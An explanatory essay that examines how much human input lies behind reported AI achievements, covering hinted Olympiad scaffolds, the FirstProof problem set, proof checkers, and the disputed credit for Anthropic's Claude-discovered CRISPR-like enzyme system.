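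Induction proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for the first and then showing that each case implies the next. Analytic geometry uses coordinates to turn a question about shapes into algebra. Huang and Yang disclosed the two sentences suggesting these methods and conceded that the suggestions pointed the model in the right direction. They argued that both methods are standard, and that a system with several agents would naturally assign one to try induction on a problem about whole numbers. In their view, the advice therefore only saved the computing needed for such a search.

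The obvious objection is that, although the advice was general, somebody had to pick the right method for each problem, as with Wu and colleagues' hint about square grids. The claim in the paper's title depended on both hinted solutions, because a gold medal that year required 35 points, which is exactly five complete solutions.

Huang and Yang's defence is stronger than it may sound. A hint from a short list of standard methods can multiply the success rate by at most the length of the list, and their scaffold could partly check, without human help, which attempt had worked.

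Huang and Yang settled much of the argument by removing the two sentences that gave hints. In a later version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved both problems without them, and Huang and Yang had changed nothing else in the code. A further version reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 solved all five problems without hints. Huang and Yang conclude that the hints mainly improved efficiency and did not create a new ability.

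They are right that the system could solve the problems unaided, but the first version was wrong to treat this as clear before anyone had tried it. The hint-free solutions also took more computing, and a customer would need to know how much more. Twice as much would hardly matter, but a thousand times as much could put the result out of reach. A replay test with many runs in each condition would measure the difference.

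The scaffold had a much larger effect than the two disputed sentences. MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, had run the same models on the same Olympiad without Huang and Yang's scaffold. Even when it chose the best of 32 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6 per cent, Grok-4 21.4 and GPT-5 38.1. With the scaffold and no hints, each scored about 85.7. Anyone who relied on the earlier figures would have badly underestimated all three models.

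The scaffold also improved results in an independent test on unseen problems. Huang and Yang had published their code before the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students took place, so they couldn't have fitted it to the competition's problems. MathArena then ran the code on those problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 94.5 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent without the scaffold.

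The scaffold failed with all three models on Problem 6, the tiling problem on which Wu and colleagues had steered their models towards square grids. According to Feng and colleagues, a January 2026 version of Gemini Deep Think could solve it with simple prompts, a great deal of computing and no internet access. The problem had been public for six months, and they don't claim that the model had never seen it. If the model hadn't seen it, the hint about square grids made up for an ability that models lacked but gained within about half a year.

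### Prompts, proofs and proof checkers

Human input is easier to document when the problem and the prompt are fixed before anyone knows how the AI will do. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released *FirstProof*, a set of ten research problems they had already solved. None of the solutions were online, except for a sketch of one. AI developers had eight days to work on the problems before the mathematicians published the answers.

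The DeepMind team copied the ten problem statements into Aletheia verbatim. A second prompt, written in advance and later published, told the system to check each answer and format it as a finished document. Nobody edited the text in between. Readers can therefore see exactly what Aletheia received, and can rule out hints in the prompts more confidently than they could from a summary of the session.

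Choosing the better of two answers still raised the reported score. The team ran Aletheia twice, with two different underlying models, and counted a problem as solved if most experts accepted either answer. Aletheia solved six problems by that standard, although two of the seven experts who judged Problem 8 disagreed with the majority. One run solved four and the other five. Six is a fair count for the two runs together, but someone who makes only one run, or has no experts to pick the better answer, should expect fewer.

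OpenAI also entered, with six solutions from an internal model. Feng and colleagues report that one was flawed and that experts regard the other five as correct. They add that OpenAI acknowledged human guidance but did not disclose what it was. Feng and colleagues work for a competitor, but their point is sound. OpenAI's five include solutions to two problems that Aletheia did not solve, and nobody can tell from the scores whether the model or the guidance explains this difference.

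Human "guidance" can mean choosing the problem, supplying an idea, checking the proof or rewriting it, and these affect credit differently.

| Result | Chose the problem | Supplied the main idea | Checked the proof | Wrote the final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights | Mathematicians | Aletheia | Aletheia and mathematicians | Mathematicians |
| Independent sets, harder extension | Mathematicians | Aletheia | Mathematicians | Mathematicians, with new proofs |
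| Olympiad Problem 1, first version | Contest organisers | A person suggested induction, and Gemini did the rest | Gemini, in the scaffold | Gemini |
| *FirstProof* | Mathematicians outside AI companies | Aletheia | Aletheia, then experts | Aletheia |

An expert who chooses problems well raises the model's success rate, even without providing any part of a proof. An evaluator can correct for this by reporting every problem tried, as the DeepMind team did with Erdős's problems. The *FirstProof* mathematicians gave the developers no choice of problems.

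Whether an expert's checking counts as help to the model depends on when it happens. If she reads a finished proof and accepts it, she only gives others more reason to trust it. If she finds a gap and sends the proof back, she has corrected the model, and the next version is partly hers. Rewriting can be equally hard to classify. Clearer wording doesn't change the mathematics, but someone who fills a gap while editing has supplied a step. The simplest remedy is to publish the model's last draft beside the finished paper so that readers can compare them.

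Some authors also submit a proof to a *proof checker*, such as Lean. They write every step in a formal language, and the program verifies that each follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If it accepts the proof, the stated theorem is correct. This removes most of the need to trust the author, human or AI, but it doesn't show who supplied the idea. The same file would pass whether the argument came from a mathematician, the model, or both working together. Evidence about credit has to come from the prompts, drafts and logs.

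A proof checker also can't verify that the formal statement is the one people cared about. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers to Erdős problems, 50 solved a version that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. A checker would presumably have accepted formal versions of those 50. People had to notice the mismatch, and any account of human input should include that judgement.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme system

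On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system contains a *reverse transcriptase*, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, which resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. The company named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Nobody yet knows what it does or has shown that it can edit genes.

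Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, takes the following details from the company's preprint. The team gave Claude Mythos 5 one research brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents worked for 21.5 hours in 949 sessions without human input. For each task, one agent did the work and another reviewed it. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports for human review.

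ART came from a tangent in this search. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, an agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic's scientists later showed in the laboratory that the repeats in the phage DNA produce a set of distinct short RNAs.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes Anthropic's account. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he told CNN that his unpublished work describes the same viral signatures and called it "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively during his doctorate, and his private Claude account held drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems. He doesn't allege that Anthropic deliberately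 took his work, and says he couldn't prove it. He thinks it more plausible that the search involved far more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If true, this rules out the two most direct ways Mestre's drafts could have reached the search. It doesn't answer his main suspicion, because Anthropic's biologists could have guided the agents without seeing his work. In its post, last modified on 28 October, Anthropic still claims that the agents received only high-level direction.

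Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, whom Recul quotes, considers such systems very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". He points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Their expertise doesn't prove that they steered the search, but they could have put a great deal of useful knowledge into a single brief.

Another Anthropic project shows how much human expertise one prompt can hold. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes using Claude to design proteins that attach to chosen targets. People wrote the working knowledge for such a project into a single protocol prompt, and eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* puts its length at roughly 16,000 words. The prompt contains no answers, since it doesn't specify where to attach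 to any target or what sequence to use, but a newcomer to protein design could not have written it.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* links to a copy of the prompt and describes the human involvement beyond it as minimal. This is fair reporting, since readers can inspect the expertise that people supplied. The example also shows that "one prompt" measures human help as poorly as "six decision points" does. The enzyme brief may have been a single sentence or long instructions on where to look. Biologists already knew that bacterial reverse transcriptases often have a partner protein and RNAs encoded beside them. If the brief told the agents to examine the neighbouring DNA, it supplied an important part of the method.

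The best evidence for Claude's contribution is the session transcripts. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats as it read the DNA. They trace this behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. A model with such signals could plausibly have noticed the pattern without being told, but the signals don't show what was in the brief or whether the model had encountered the system before.

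Even if Mestre found the pattern first, Claude may have found it independently, as Aletheia apparently did with four Erdős problems. A match between Mestre's drafts and the preprint wouldn't by itself show copying, because any correct analysis of the same DNA would find the same repeats. Shared details that the DNA doesn't determine, such as an unusual way of grouping the enzymes or the same mistake, would be much stronger evidence of copying.

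| Open question | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did people steer the search? | The full research brief, the scaffold's instructions and any earlier trial runs |
| Did an agent notice the repeats unprompted? | The complete transcript of that session and of any that passed information to it |
| How much did people select? | All 19 reports, with the reasons for taking ART to the laboratory |
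| Did Mestre's work reach the model or the biologists? | Training-data records, his account's settings and logs of who opened his files |
| Did Mestre find the pattern first? | Dated copies of his drafts and analyses |

If the scientists had tried several briefs in earlier trial runs and improved each one after reading the results, the final 21.5 hours could contain no human input and still depend heavily on what they had learned. An independent reviewer could examine the confidential records, including Mestre's drafts, without either side having to publish them.

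Anthropic could also rerun the search with the same brief, using a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his work. If agents noticed the repeats again, they would not have needed his drafts. If they missed the repeats, it might only be because the older model is worse at reading DNA.
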